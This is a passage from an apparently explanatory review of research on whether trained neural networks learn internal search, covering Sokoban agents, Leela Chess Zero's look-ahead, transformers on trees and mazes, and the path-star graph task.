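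To test whether the network relied on the path channels, the researchers erased what those channels had carried over from earlier and let the network recompute them from the board. This cut the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The path channels outnumber the others, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the success rate by 41.3%.

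A route begins when the layers that read the board place short arrows beside boxes and targets. *Extension kernels* then lengthen the route, usually one square at a time. Some extend it forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. Separate kernels let a route turn, but they have smaller weights than the straight ones, so routes tend to turn only when something blocks the way ahead. Negative numbers at walls and targets stop a route from growing too far.

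The same negative numbers make the network backtrack. In one large level, a route growing back from the target reached a junction and followed one branch into a wall. The extension kernels carried the wall's negative number back along the route. This weakened the arrows leading to the dead end until another branch could grow from the junction, meet the route coming from the box and complete the plan. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network didn't backtrack and drew its route through the wall.

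If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the weaker one soon disappears. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Normally, one disappeared within two moves. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both stayed active. Routes compete this way only in the channels for the next ten or so moves. Other channels hold later moves, so the network can keep a plan for one box on a square that another box will cross first.

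These mechanisms correspond to the three parts of search. The extension kernels act as a partial world model, because they encode where each push takes a box, and the negative numbers at walls encode which pushes are impossible. An arrow's strength works as an evaluation, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. The competition between directions selects a route. But the parts overlap heavily, because the same arrows record and score a route, and the same kernels extend the route and pass its score along.

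This score differs a little from the reward. Every move lowers the reward, so shorter routes are better, but the arrows don't measure length. The network tends to favour whichever route connects first, which is usually the shorter one because routes grow at similar speeds. To separate the effect of length from that of connecting first, the researchers gave the network two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares from completion. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

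Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs harmlessly from the reward. In their 2024 paper, they had reported with low confidence that the same network did not search. They had found no sign that it scored its plans or held two at once, and the benefit of waiting did not depend on how many positions A* had to examine.

The later work found competing routes and a rough score for each, which removes two of the three reasons for doubt. The network probably searches by the 2024 paper's definition, which allows the competing plans to be partial. It fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition less well, because its objective exists only in how targets and walls strengthen or weaken its arrows. It also isn't a general-purpose searcher, since it can find routes to targets in any layout but can't accept a different kind of goal.

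The account also doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

### When the plans appeared

To find out when planning developed, Bush and colleagues tested the 50 checkpoints from the first 50 million of their agent's 250 million training steps. They trained new probes for each checkpoint, because the plans concern the agent's future moves, which change as it learns. They also measured how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each checkpoint solved when it first waited five steps than when it didn't, and how much its plan improved while it waited.

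All three measures rose over the same period. Most of the growth in the plan representations came early, and by 50 million steps the probes did only somewhat worse than on the finished agent. At all three layers, checkpoints gained little from waiting when their plans were poorly formed and more when their plans were well formed.

The pattern fits gradual growth. If a plan were useless until every part of it worked, the probe scores could have risen for a long time before the agent gained anything from waiting. But an agent that follows a plan at every move still gains nothing from waiting if the plan is complete after the first three rounds. So the checkpoints show when the agent became able to improve a plan with more time, but its plans may have affected its moves before then.

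General improvement in play could also have raised all three measures. A probe has to predict what the agent will do, and an agent that moves at random is hard to predict whatever is in its memory, so probe scores would rise as play became more consistent. Waiting helps only on levels the agent can almost solve, and early in training these include very few levels of medium difficulty. Bush and colleagues say that the agent benefits reliably from waiting only once its plans are sufficiently formed. That suggests the plans came first, but the two measures rose too closely together for the correlation to establish the order, or whether either caused the other.

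In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues followed training for longer, comparing how many levels each checkpoint solved with and without eight waiting steps. Waiting began to help within the first 70 million steps of training. After that, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, probably because the network learned to solve more of the medium levels without waiting.

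The network also learned to take extra time to plan. Before a push it couldn't undo, it often walked in a circle back to the square where it started. Its plan changed 60% faster during these loops than during other moves. To check that the network was waiting and not just lost, the researchers trained it with an extra action that did nothing and carried a smaller penalty than a move. The network then spent more of its pauses standing still, but their total length stayed the same.

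In their version of the game, each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward and finishing a level adds 10. A four-step loop therefore loses 0.4, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. Guez and colleagues' design fixes the number of rounds per move, but the network learned to get more rounds by making extra moves. This behaviour could develop only after extra rounds had begun to improve the plan, so it is a plausible case of one piece of planning creating a use for the next.

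### A jump in the wiring?

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights in earlier checkpoints. For the channels that compete over a box's next push, they measured how strongly each direction reinforced itself and affected the others. In the finished network, the self-connections are positive and the connections between directions are negative.

Both kinds of connection stayed close to zero for the first 10 million steps. Between 10 and 19 million, the self-connections became positive and the others negative. The researchers combined the two strengths into a single score,

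(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|),

where "self" is the average strength of the self-connections and "cross" is the average strength of the connections between directions. The score went from about −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. They describe this as a rapid phase transition.

But this score exaggerates how sudden the change was. It equals +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however weak both are. Strengths of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same score as 0.5 and −0.2, which are roughly the values at the end of training. If both strengths drifted smoothly through zero at about the same time, the score would still jump from −1 to +1. The strengths kept growing long after 19 million steps, so the competition between routes may have started weak and gradually become stronger.

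The first 10 million steps, 0.5% of the two billion, could still have been a short plateau like the one in the earlier toy model. The paper says that the extension kernels and the competition emerged in distinct phases, but its reported measurements are of the competition and don't separately show when the extension kernels emerged. A self-connection in the "push right" channels may also include the kernels that extend a route to the right, so the score can't separate the two mechanisms.

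The network may already have been fairly good at the game by the time this wiring had its final pattern. The DRC that Guez and colleagues trained with a very similar method solved 80% of new levels after 20 million steps, but that was a different training run, so the comparison is only rough. Switching off the extension kernels at checkpoints before and after 19 million steps would test more directly whether early, weak routes were already helping.

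### Why part of a route could help

An extension kernel could be useful before the rest of the algorithm exists. Suppose a box must be pushed right along a row to a target, and the network needs a "push right" arrow on every square where a push begins. If the layers that read the board place one arrow on the box and another just before the target, the network has a complete plan for routes of up to two pushes. One round of extension from both ends covers four pushes, and a second round covers six, the most a box can need in an eight-square row.

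Each round therefore solves some new cases, as in the wave through the maze. The reward also helps. The network gets some for every box that reaches a target, so planning a good route for one box is rewarded even if the network has no plan for the other three.

The remaining mechanisms could also have started as heuristics. A negative number at a wall is useful by itself because it discourages pushes into the wall. Once extension kernels exist, they can carry the same number back along a route, so backtracking doesn't need a separate mechanism. Competition between directions could have begun as a way to settle conflicts between heuristics.

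The network also has to estimate its future reward, which depends partly on how many moves remain, and the arrows may have helped with this. Taufeeque and colleagues think the finished network probably makes the estimate by counting the squares in its path channels. If early versions did the same, training would have improved the arrows because they made the estimate more accurate, even before they changed any moves. This would be the kind of separate use that weakens the coordination argument. It remains a guess, since the researchers inferred the counting from the finished network.

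An experiment with larger boards fits this gradual account. On a 40-by-40 level, the original network failed because its arrows faded after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain its memory by 1.2, and the network then solved the level. They also had to replace the part of the network that turns the plan into a move, because it worked only on boards of the original size. (The paper's main text gives the kernel factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows a network with that factor looping on a 40-by-40 level.)

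So a small change in the strength of existing kernels lets the network plan further ahead. The network had trained only on small boards, and its weak kernels suggest that training had strengthened them only as much as those boards required. But the experiment started with a network that could already plan, so it shows how training could extend a search but not how the first kernels formed.

To check whether the pieces developed only from lucky starting weights, the researchers examined four more networks trained from different random seeds. All four had path channels for near and distant moves and kernels that extended routes in both directions, and most had a clear pattern of competition. Training seems to reach this algorithm reliably, at least with this network design and these levels.

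### What the architecture supplied

The DRC's design makes a route-extending rule unusually easy to learn. Its memory is laid out like the board, and its kernels connect neighbouring squares. It uses the same kernels on every square and in every round, so training on a push in one corner helps it learn the rule for the whole board. A network with different weights for each of the 64 squares would have to learn the rule for each square separately.

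Guez and colleagues trained several other designs on the same levels, which gives some idea of how much these features matter.

| Network | What its design supplies | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Grid and repeated layers | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Grid, no repeated layers | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | Grid, no repeated layers | 25% | 92% |
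| LSTM with three layers run three times | Repeated layers, memory without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| Imagination-augmented agent | Grid and a hand-built simulation loop | 21% | 84% |
| Value iteration network | Grid and a hand-built planning module | 12% | 56% |

Networks with a grid but no repeated layers learned much more slowly than the DRC but almost caught up in the end. The network with repeated layers but no grid in its memory did worse. The designs differ in size and other details, so the table can't isolate the effect of each feature. The table does show that more built-in planning isn't always better. The value iteration network improved fastest at first on simple navigation, but its planning module was a poor match for Sokoban.

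Bush and colleagues also looked for plans in other designs. One DRC had nine separate layers that each ran once per move, and another had a single layer that ran nine times. After 100 million steps, the first solved 94.2% of new levels and the second 84.9%. Both contained readable plans that affected their moves, but five waiting steps helped the nine-layer network solve 5.3% more medium levels and the single-layer network only 0.8% more. Running nine different layers was therefore more effective than repeating one layer's smaller set of weights nine times.

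The more important test used a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers, each with its own weights, and no memory between moves. Its plans for the boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block, and its plans for its own steps up to about the sixteenth. Editing the plans in the first block changed its routes very reliably. Taufeeque and colleagues also found in 2024 that a ResNet's plans affected its moves. So training can build something like this planning without repeated layers, though the evidence is still preliminary. Bush and colleagues showed the plan's development for only four levels, and in two of them the network hadn't found a working plan by the tenth block.

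The ResNet still had a grid that matched the board, as did every network in which these researchers found plans. Sokoban also suits such a grid well, because nothing moves unless the agent moves it. To test a less static game, Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, where the agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The probes that had predicted the agent's steps in Sokoban worked poorly here. After some experimentation, the researchers could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but much less accurately than in Sokoban. The agent seemed to plan towards a nearby goal, such as a pill that would let it eat ghosts, and to change large parts of its plan as it went. Because the ghosts move, a long route may be out of date before the agent can follow it, so training would reward each extra square of planning less.

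## Does a chess network search, or only look ahead?

In chess, an opponent replies to every move, so a network can't plan by drawing fixed routes on the board as the Sokoban networks do. Researchers have looked for other forms of planning in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an engine modelled on AlphaZero. They have found strong evidence that its network uses predicted future moves to choose the present one, and much weaker evidence that it compares alternatives.

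### A network that imitates a search

Leela normally relies on a tree search that programmers wrote. Its network has a *policy head*, which gives every legal move a probability, and a *value head*, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

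Q + cP√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, P is the policy head's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all moves available at that point, and c is a factor that grows slowly. So the search concentrates on moves with a high policy probability or a high average value so far. The engine plays the move with the most visits.

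To look for search that training might have built, researchers switch off the search program and study the policy network alone. The network runs once through its 15 layers and outputs move probabilities. It is still strong on its own. A bot using only a policy network, slightly smaller than this one, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above those of most amateurs.

Leela's developers trained the network to reproduce the results of a tree search. For each position in the training games, the network's target was the share of visits that each move received in a search guided by an earlier network. If the search gives a move 90% of its visits and the network gives it a probability of 20%, the gradient pushes that move's score up with a strength of 0.7. The network therefore gets a worked-out answer for every position, while the Sokoban agents had to learn from later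 rewards which moves had been good. On difficult puzzles, the training search typically makes more than 800 visits, and the network has to approximate the result in one pass.

The training target doesn't include the lines the search examined, so the network can match it in any way that works. Better heuristics and look-ahead both lower the loss. But the target is a direct signal, which makes Leela a favourable case for learned look-ahead. A network that learned only from wins and losses would get much less guidance.

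### Signs of a future move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) first selected positions that simple heuristics handle badly. They took 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded any in which a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to one of the winning side's moves. Of the rest, they kept only the puzzles, about 22,500, in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious.

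In one of the positions, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether the activations for h4 affect the choice of the knight move.

The researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They picked alterations that hardly changed the small network's output, because a simple heuristic would probably miss them too. Then they ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy.

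They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's destination square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Replacing those on whichever of the other squares had the largest effect in each puzzle, out of the 61 left after excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

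The information on that square also has to reach the first move. One attention head in a late layer often carries it from the third move's destination to the first move's. The head has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. Cutting only the connection between these two squares lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together.

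Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move, given the destination of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't simply working out the answer itself.

The choice of puzzles limits how far these results generalise. In 83% of them, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining puzzles, where cutting the head's other 4,095 connections had a larger effect than cutting the single one. Some of this mechanism may therefore be specialised for sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, since heuristics may be enough in ordinary ones.

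### Heads that follow the pieces

Many of Leela's attention heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. From any square, a "knight head" attends to the squares a knight could jump to. Jenner and colleagues inspected the attention patterns and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360, spread fairly evenly through the layers.

To test whether look-ahead depends on these heads, they used puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move. If the third move was a rook move to h4, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook's arrival but had more trouble working out what the rook would do there. In 60% of puzzles, blocking these heads lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other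 pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

Heuristics could plausibly use these heads before look-ahead does. A knight head can show which enemy pieces a knight attacks, which friendly pieces it protects, and whether it threatens two pieces at once. Each helps predict good moves without look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues think the heads probably serve many simpler functions.

Look-ahead could then use the same heads on a piece that hasn't reached its square yet. If the network represented "a rook may come to h4" much as it represents "there is a rook on h4", the rook heads could process both. The network would still have to learn to write the future rook into its representation of h4, but it wouldn't need a second mechanism for working out what rooks attack. That would leave fewer of the missing connections that make the coordination problem hard.

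Leela's layers have separate weights, so the network has to learn how a knight moves again in each layer that uses the rule. If each copy of the rule is useful for ordinary attacks and defences, it can get its own training signal even though few positions need deep look-ahead.

This history is plausible, but the experiments tested only a finished network. The heads could have formed at the same time as look-ahead, and no result shows that they were useful earlier. The network also didn't have to learn from games which squares some piece could reach in one move from a given square, because the input for each square lists them.

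### Longer lines and second choices

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied similar tests to longer solutions. Replacing activations on the fifth move's destination square affected the choice of the first move in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth, had a small effect that varied between puzzles, and a probe on the trained network could find it only slightly better than a probe on an untrained one. Seven moves is therefore close to the limit of what the network can use, and it does not handle that depth reliably.

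The same attention head works at several depths. It responds most strongly when a player moves a piece to a square, the opponent replies on that square, and the player's next move goes elsewhere. The pattern can begin with the first, third or fifth move. This suggests that training produced one rule that the network can apply further along a line of moves, rather than a separate rule for each depth.

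But the rule has exceptions. The head matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't. Some kinds of puzzle don't depend strongly on any single head, and at least one kind didn't follow the pattern Cruz proposed. Leela's look-ahead may be a collection of specialised mechanisms, each triggered by a certain kind of position.

The experiment most relevant to search looked at positions with two promising lines. Cruz needed puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted with high confidence how both lines would continue. The important squares also had to be distinct, and neither line could depend on an immediate checkmate. About 600 of more than four million puzzles qualified.

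Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. If the network had represented only its top line, disrupting the other should have made no difference. So it seems to use predictions about at least two lines at once. The samples were small, though, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group.

The two lines may not interact before the network's output layer, which converts the scores of all the legal moves into probabilities that add up to 100%. If two moves each have a probability of 50%, lowering one move's score by 1 raises the other's probability to 73%. Each first move could therefore get its score from a separate chain of look-ahead, with the output layer making the only comparison. That would still be a simple way to select between lines, but the network's designers built in the selection step.

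Cruz acknowledges that these tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned to recognise that a sacrifice, a forced capture and an open file together usually lead to a win. Its activations would then contain the later moves even if it hadn't worked out their consequences one by one.

### Correct solutions that the network overrides

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the same Leela network one layer at a time. They switched off every layer after a chosen one and passed the result to the policy head, which gave the move the network would have played if it had stopped there. They then ran a tournament between these truncated networks.

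| Layers used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, input only | 351 |
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1117 |
| 13 | 1356 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| All 15 | 2268 |

On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead predicts that the stronger player will score about 91% of the available game points. Playing strength rises quickly in the first layers, levels off in the middle and climbs steeply in the last few. The middle layers may still prepare information that only later layers can use. The order of the layers also doesn't show the order in which training built them.

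The preferred move often changes from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the input favoured queen moves and the early layers favoured captures. The winning knight sacrifice then led for three layers, lost first place to a queen check, regained it, lost it again to a quiet rook move, and ranked first in the last two layers. Across ordinary positions, the ranking of moves in the middle layers barely correlates with the final ranking, so the network is reordering the moves rather than just becoming more confident in an early choice.

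Sometimes the reordering discards the right answer. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if some earlier layer solves it but the full network doesn't. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead of the solution.

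An earlier layer might have found these solutions by luck, since most of them begin with a capture or a check and the earlier layers tend to favour aggressive moves. To check, the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

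They also cut the connection that carries information from the third move to the first, in forgotten puzzles where the network showed signs of look-ahead and ranked the right move first just before the last layer. This knocked the right move out of first place in 30% of them, so look-ahead was contributing to at least some of the discarded solutions. In the other 70%, different heads or simple heuristics may have been enough to keep the move first.

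Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned bias toward safe play, because the late layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test this, they calculated which change in the activations would make the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations in the opposite direction just before the last layer. They chose the strength of the push using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The push recovered 71.7% of the puzzles in the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Random pushes had far less effect on the general set.

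This is good evidence that the preference helps suppress the solutions, but it may not account for the full 71.7%. Puzzles reward bold moves much more often than ordinary games do, so almost any push towards boldness should help. With the same push, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to recover. To check whether the push simply favoured captures and checks, the researchers compared many chess concepts and found that the one about the opponent's threats worked better than its link to such moves would predict.

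When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. If the network had trained on these positions, the loss would have pushed it towards the solution, so the preference doesn't come from a faulty training target. The researchers think the network most likely never trained on these positions.

Training would still keep the preference if it helps in most positions. The last layer raises the average loss on forgotten puzzles from about 1.72 to 2.22, but lowers it on solved puzzles from about 1.03 to 0.52. There are 2.7 times as many solved puzzles, so the average loss across both groups falls. The last layer also adds almost 600 Elo points, which shows that its changes help in ordinary games.

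Leela therefore doesn't seem to be replacing heuristics with look-ahead all at once. It uses both in the same forward pass, and either can determine the move. This resembles the mixture that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted, and it complicates Ruthenis's expectation that a planner would eventually take over. Training does little to strengthen a planner that is right in rare positions if the heuristic that overrides it is right in common ones.

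### How much of this is search?

Leela's network has something like each of the three parts of search. Its piece-movement heads and representations of future moves act as a partial world model. In at least some positions, the network represents more than one line, and its output layer selects among their first moves. Researchers haven't found an internal evaluator that scores the predicted positions.

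The value head evaluates positions well, but it reads the activations only after the last layer, alongside the policy head, so its estimate comes too late to affect the move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the value head on two positions for each forgotten puzzle: the one after the solution and the one after the move the network preferred. In 97% of these puzzles, it gave the position after the solution the better chance of winning. The network could recognise the better outcome when given the resulting position, but it hadn't used that evaluation to choose its move.

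The external tree search explicitly passes the value of each new position back along the line and uses the averages to decide which moves to examine next. It chose the right first move in 54% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions and in 92% when limited to 128. The policy network has no comparable way to return to a discarded move after the last layer.

Leela's network may search in some tactical positions under the loosest definition, which requires only scoring a few candidates by their predicted consequences and picking the best. The evidence doesn't establish search in Hubinger and colleagues' stricter sense, because no one has identified an objective inside the network that it uses to score lines of play. Jenner and colleagues describe their finding as look-ahead and say they didn't test whether the network compares lines. In the Sokoban studies, researchers went further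 by tracing how competing routes suppress each other. Leela's network also isn't a general-purpose searcher, because the chess experiments give no sign that it can accept a goal other than playing chess well.

A more decisive test would leave both lines intact and change only how good one of the final positions looks. If the network switched lines when the predicted outcome became slightly worse, the switch would be hard to explain unless the network compared outcomes. Replacing a square's activations, as Cruz did, is a much cruder change because it may remove a line from consideration altogether.

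### What checkpoints show about chess

The closest evidence on how look-ahead develops during training comes from AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for a wide range of human chess concepts at many checkpoints and in every part of the network.

Many of the concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. They developed in a very similar way in a second training run. The researchers also tested which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only relatively late.

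This order fits the idea that training learns simple, widely useful heuristics first. A network can also use information about piece movement without looking ahead, since mobility helps to evaluate the current position. But McGrath and colleagues measured correlations, so their probes couldn't show whether the network used a concept to choose moves.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) also used AlphaZero's training history, but to select complex positions from which to extract new chess concepts. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes and training generations, but these were separate networks rather than stages of a single training run. None of these studies tracks look-ahead during training.

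Repeating Jenner and colleagues' interventions on checkpoints from a single training run, with the same puzzles each time, could fill this gap. If the reuse account is right, the piece-movement heads should form early and help with ordinary moves, and blocking them on a future move's square should begin to matter only later. If the heads and their role in look-ahead appeared together, the account would lose much of its support.

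The result would also depend on which training run they chose. The Leela network in these studies learned from games that an earlier network had already played using search, so it had a strong search to imitate from the first training step. AlphaZero learned from its own games, and its search improved along with its network. Early in AlphaZero's training, the search relied on a poor evaluator, so it would have been a much less reliable guide to which lines were worth exploring.

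## When does training on mazes and graphs fail to produce search?

Researchers know several correct algorithms for finding a path through a graph, which is a set of points (*nodes*) joined by links. So they can check whether a trained network runs one of these algorithms. They can also change the training examples one feature at a time to see which changes make training fail.

### Working backwards from the goal

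In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on trees of 16 nodes, in which each node leads to at most two others. The network received a shuffled list of the tree's links and a goal at the end of one branch, and had to output the path from the root to the goal one node at a time, with the root given as the starting node. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

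Suppose node 1 leads to 2 and 3, node 3 leads to 4 and 5, node 5 leads to 6 and 7, and the goal is 7. The network works out the first move from node 1 as follows:

1. Layer 1 copies the start of each link onto its end, so the position for 7 also records 5, and the position for 5 also records 3. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network produces its output.
2. An attention head in layer 2 looks for the link that ends at 7, finds that it starts at 5, and copies 5 to the last position.
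3. A head in layer 3 does the same for 5 and finds 3.
4. Node 3 is next to the current node, so the network outputs 3.

Layers 2 to 6 can each climb one level this way, so the network can trace back five steps from the goal. To test this account, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head's output encodes only that node, the swap should make no difference. The network performed nearly as well after the swap on paths of up to five steps.

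For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the results at positions whose original contents it no longer needs, such as the commas between links, and its last layers join the overlapping stretches of path. Replacing the contents of these positions had almost no effect for paths of up to five steps but a significant effect for longer ones. The last two layers also apply a heuristic that favours neighbouring nodes with further links over dead ends, which often gives the right move when the path to the goal is too long to trace.

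The task includes an easy case that training could learn first. At node 5, the network only has to copy the goal. At node 3 it has to climb one level, and at node 1 two. Each extra level therefore corrects some moves that shorter climbs get wrong, as each extra round does in the wave through the maze. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed the finished network, so they don't show whether training added the levels in that order.

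The network's task was also easier than search. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so climbing from the goal never involves a choice. The network uses future steps to choose the present one, but it doesn't compare routes as it climbs.

### Maps and attractions

A transformer that solves mazes also seems to form an internal map of the maze. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained four probes for every square, one for each direction, to predict the maze's structure. As early as the second layer, the probes could reconstruct mazes from the activations at a single position, the marker where the path begins. The probes were most accurate on the transformer that solved mazes best.

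A later study, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), examined whether such a network uses its map. According to the summary in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the study found that the map affects the transformer's output, and that the transformer can work with more active map features at once than occurred in training. The summary also describes "adjacency heads", which follow the links between neighbouring squares. So these networks have part of a world model, but a map of the walls doesn't explain how they find a route through the maze.

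*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that looks for cheese in mazes. Several channels in its network track where the cheese is. The researchers could redirect the agent by replacing the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. But when the cheese in that other maze was in the bottom right, the agent usually headed for the top right, where the cheese had been in training.

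Two attractions, one to the cheese and one to the top right corner, explain much of this agent's behaviour, and their relative strength depends on the situation. The agent doesn't need to compare plans internally to behave this way. But the attractions explain only where it is heading, not how it gets around walls, so the experiment doesn't rule out some route-finding as well.

### The star that networks can't solve

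Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that looks even easier than searching a tree. In a *path-star* graph, several unbranched arms of equal length extend from a central node. The network receives the graph's links in random order, along with the central node and the end node of one arm, and must output that arm from the centre outwards.

Here is a small example with three arms:

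- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

If the target is 7, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The only choice is the first move from 4, to 9, 8 or 5, because that move determines the rest of the arm. A random guess is right a third of the time with three arms, 50% of the time with two, and 10% of the time with ten.

Language models usually train by *teacher-forcing*. For each step of an answer, the network sees the correct earlier steps and predicts the next one. When it predicts 2, it can already see 8, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 8. It can then predict 7 by finding the link that starts at 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

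The shortcut doesn't work for the first move, because three links start at 4. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the loss on 2 and 7 is close to zero, while the loss on 8 stays at about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. To reduce the loss on 8, the network has to trace back from 7 to 2 and from 2 to 8. Tracing back only one step gets it to 2, which doesn't help it choose between 9, 8 and 5.

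The learner has to get every step right at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, if a learner gets feedback only on the first move, the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the length of the arm. For example, if each of four steps could use any of ten operations, there would be 10,000 combinations to try. The proof assumes that one wrong operation makes the answer useless, so it describes the worst case for gradual learning.

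In their experiments, small and large transformers and Mamba, a network with a different design, all performed at about chance. The training and test graphs had the same shape, and the networks fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly. To check for the shortcut, the researchers supplied a random first move. The networks then followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the target.

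The task became much easier when the network had to give the arm in reverse order, because each node then has only one possible predecessor. Hiding the correct earlier steps during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs. When it did, the network learned the nodes nearest the target first and worked back towards the centre.

### The shortcut is not the whole problem

The shortcut alone doesn't explain the failure, because networks also fail when there is no shortcut to learn. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, removed the shortcut by asking for only the first move, and all 11 training runs failed with each number of arms from two to five. Bachmann and Nagarajan did the same experiment in the final version of their paper. They argue that the shortcut prevents learning indirectly, by using up the training signal from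 the later steps, which could have helped the network learn to trace the arm.

Frydenlund also proved that transformers can represent a solution, so the failure is that training does not find one. Part of the difficulty is that each position in an ordinary language model can use information only from earlier positions. Since the links are listed in random order, the network needs different rules for a link that comes before its neighbour and one that comes after it.

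Transformers without this restriction did better. Frydenlund trained them on the same graphs with different targets, so they couldn't rely on accidental patterns linking a graph to one target. With enough layers, they succeeded in all 11 runs for two, three and five arms, and in 91% of runs for four arms.

Frydenlund's follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that ordinary language models can learn the task too, at least on small graphs. One method was to choose the target at random from all the nodes on an arm, instead of always using the last one. In the example, the target could then be 8, 2 or 7. If each is equally likely and the network guesses whenever it can't trace far enough back, its accuracy on the first move is:

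| Steps the network can trace back | Target always at the end | Target anywhere on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 56% |
| 1 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |

When targets vary, each step the network learns to trace along an arm improves some answers, whereas with a fixed target nothing improves until it can trace the whole arm. Varying the length of the arms has the same effect as varying the targets, and it also made the task learnable. Training had to include easier versions of the first move, but it didn't have to remove the shortcut, which remained available in both cases.

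Other changes also worked, including hiding some of the earlier steps and training the network to rank all the coming nodes in order. Training on certain branching trees even taught networks to solve stars, although training on stars directly had failed. Frydenlund explains all of these successes by *decomposition*, meaning that the changes let training reward parts of the task separately. None of the changes kept working reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous. Varying the target was also sensitive to the setup, and worked in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original experiment.

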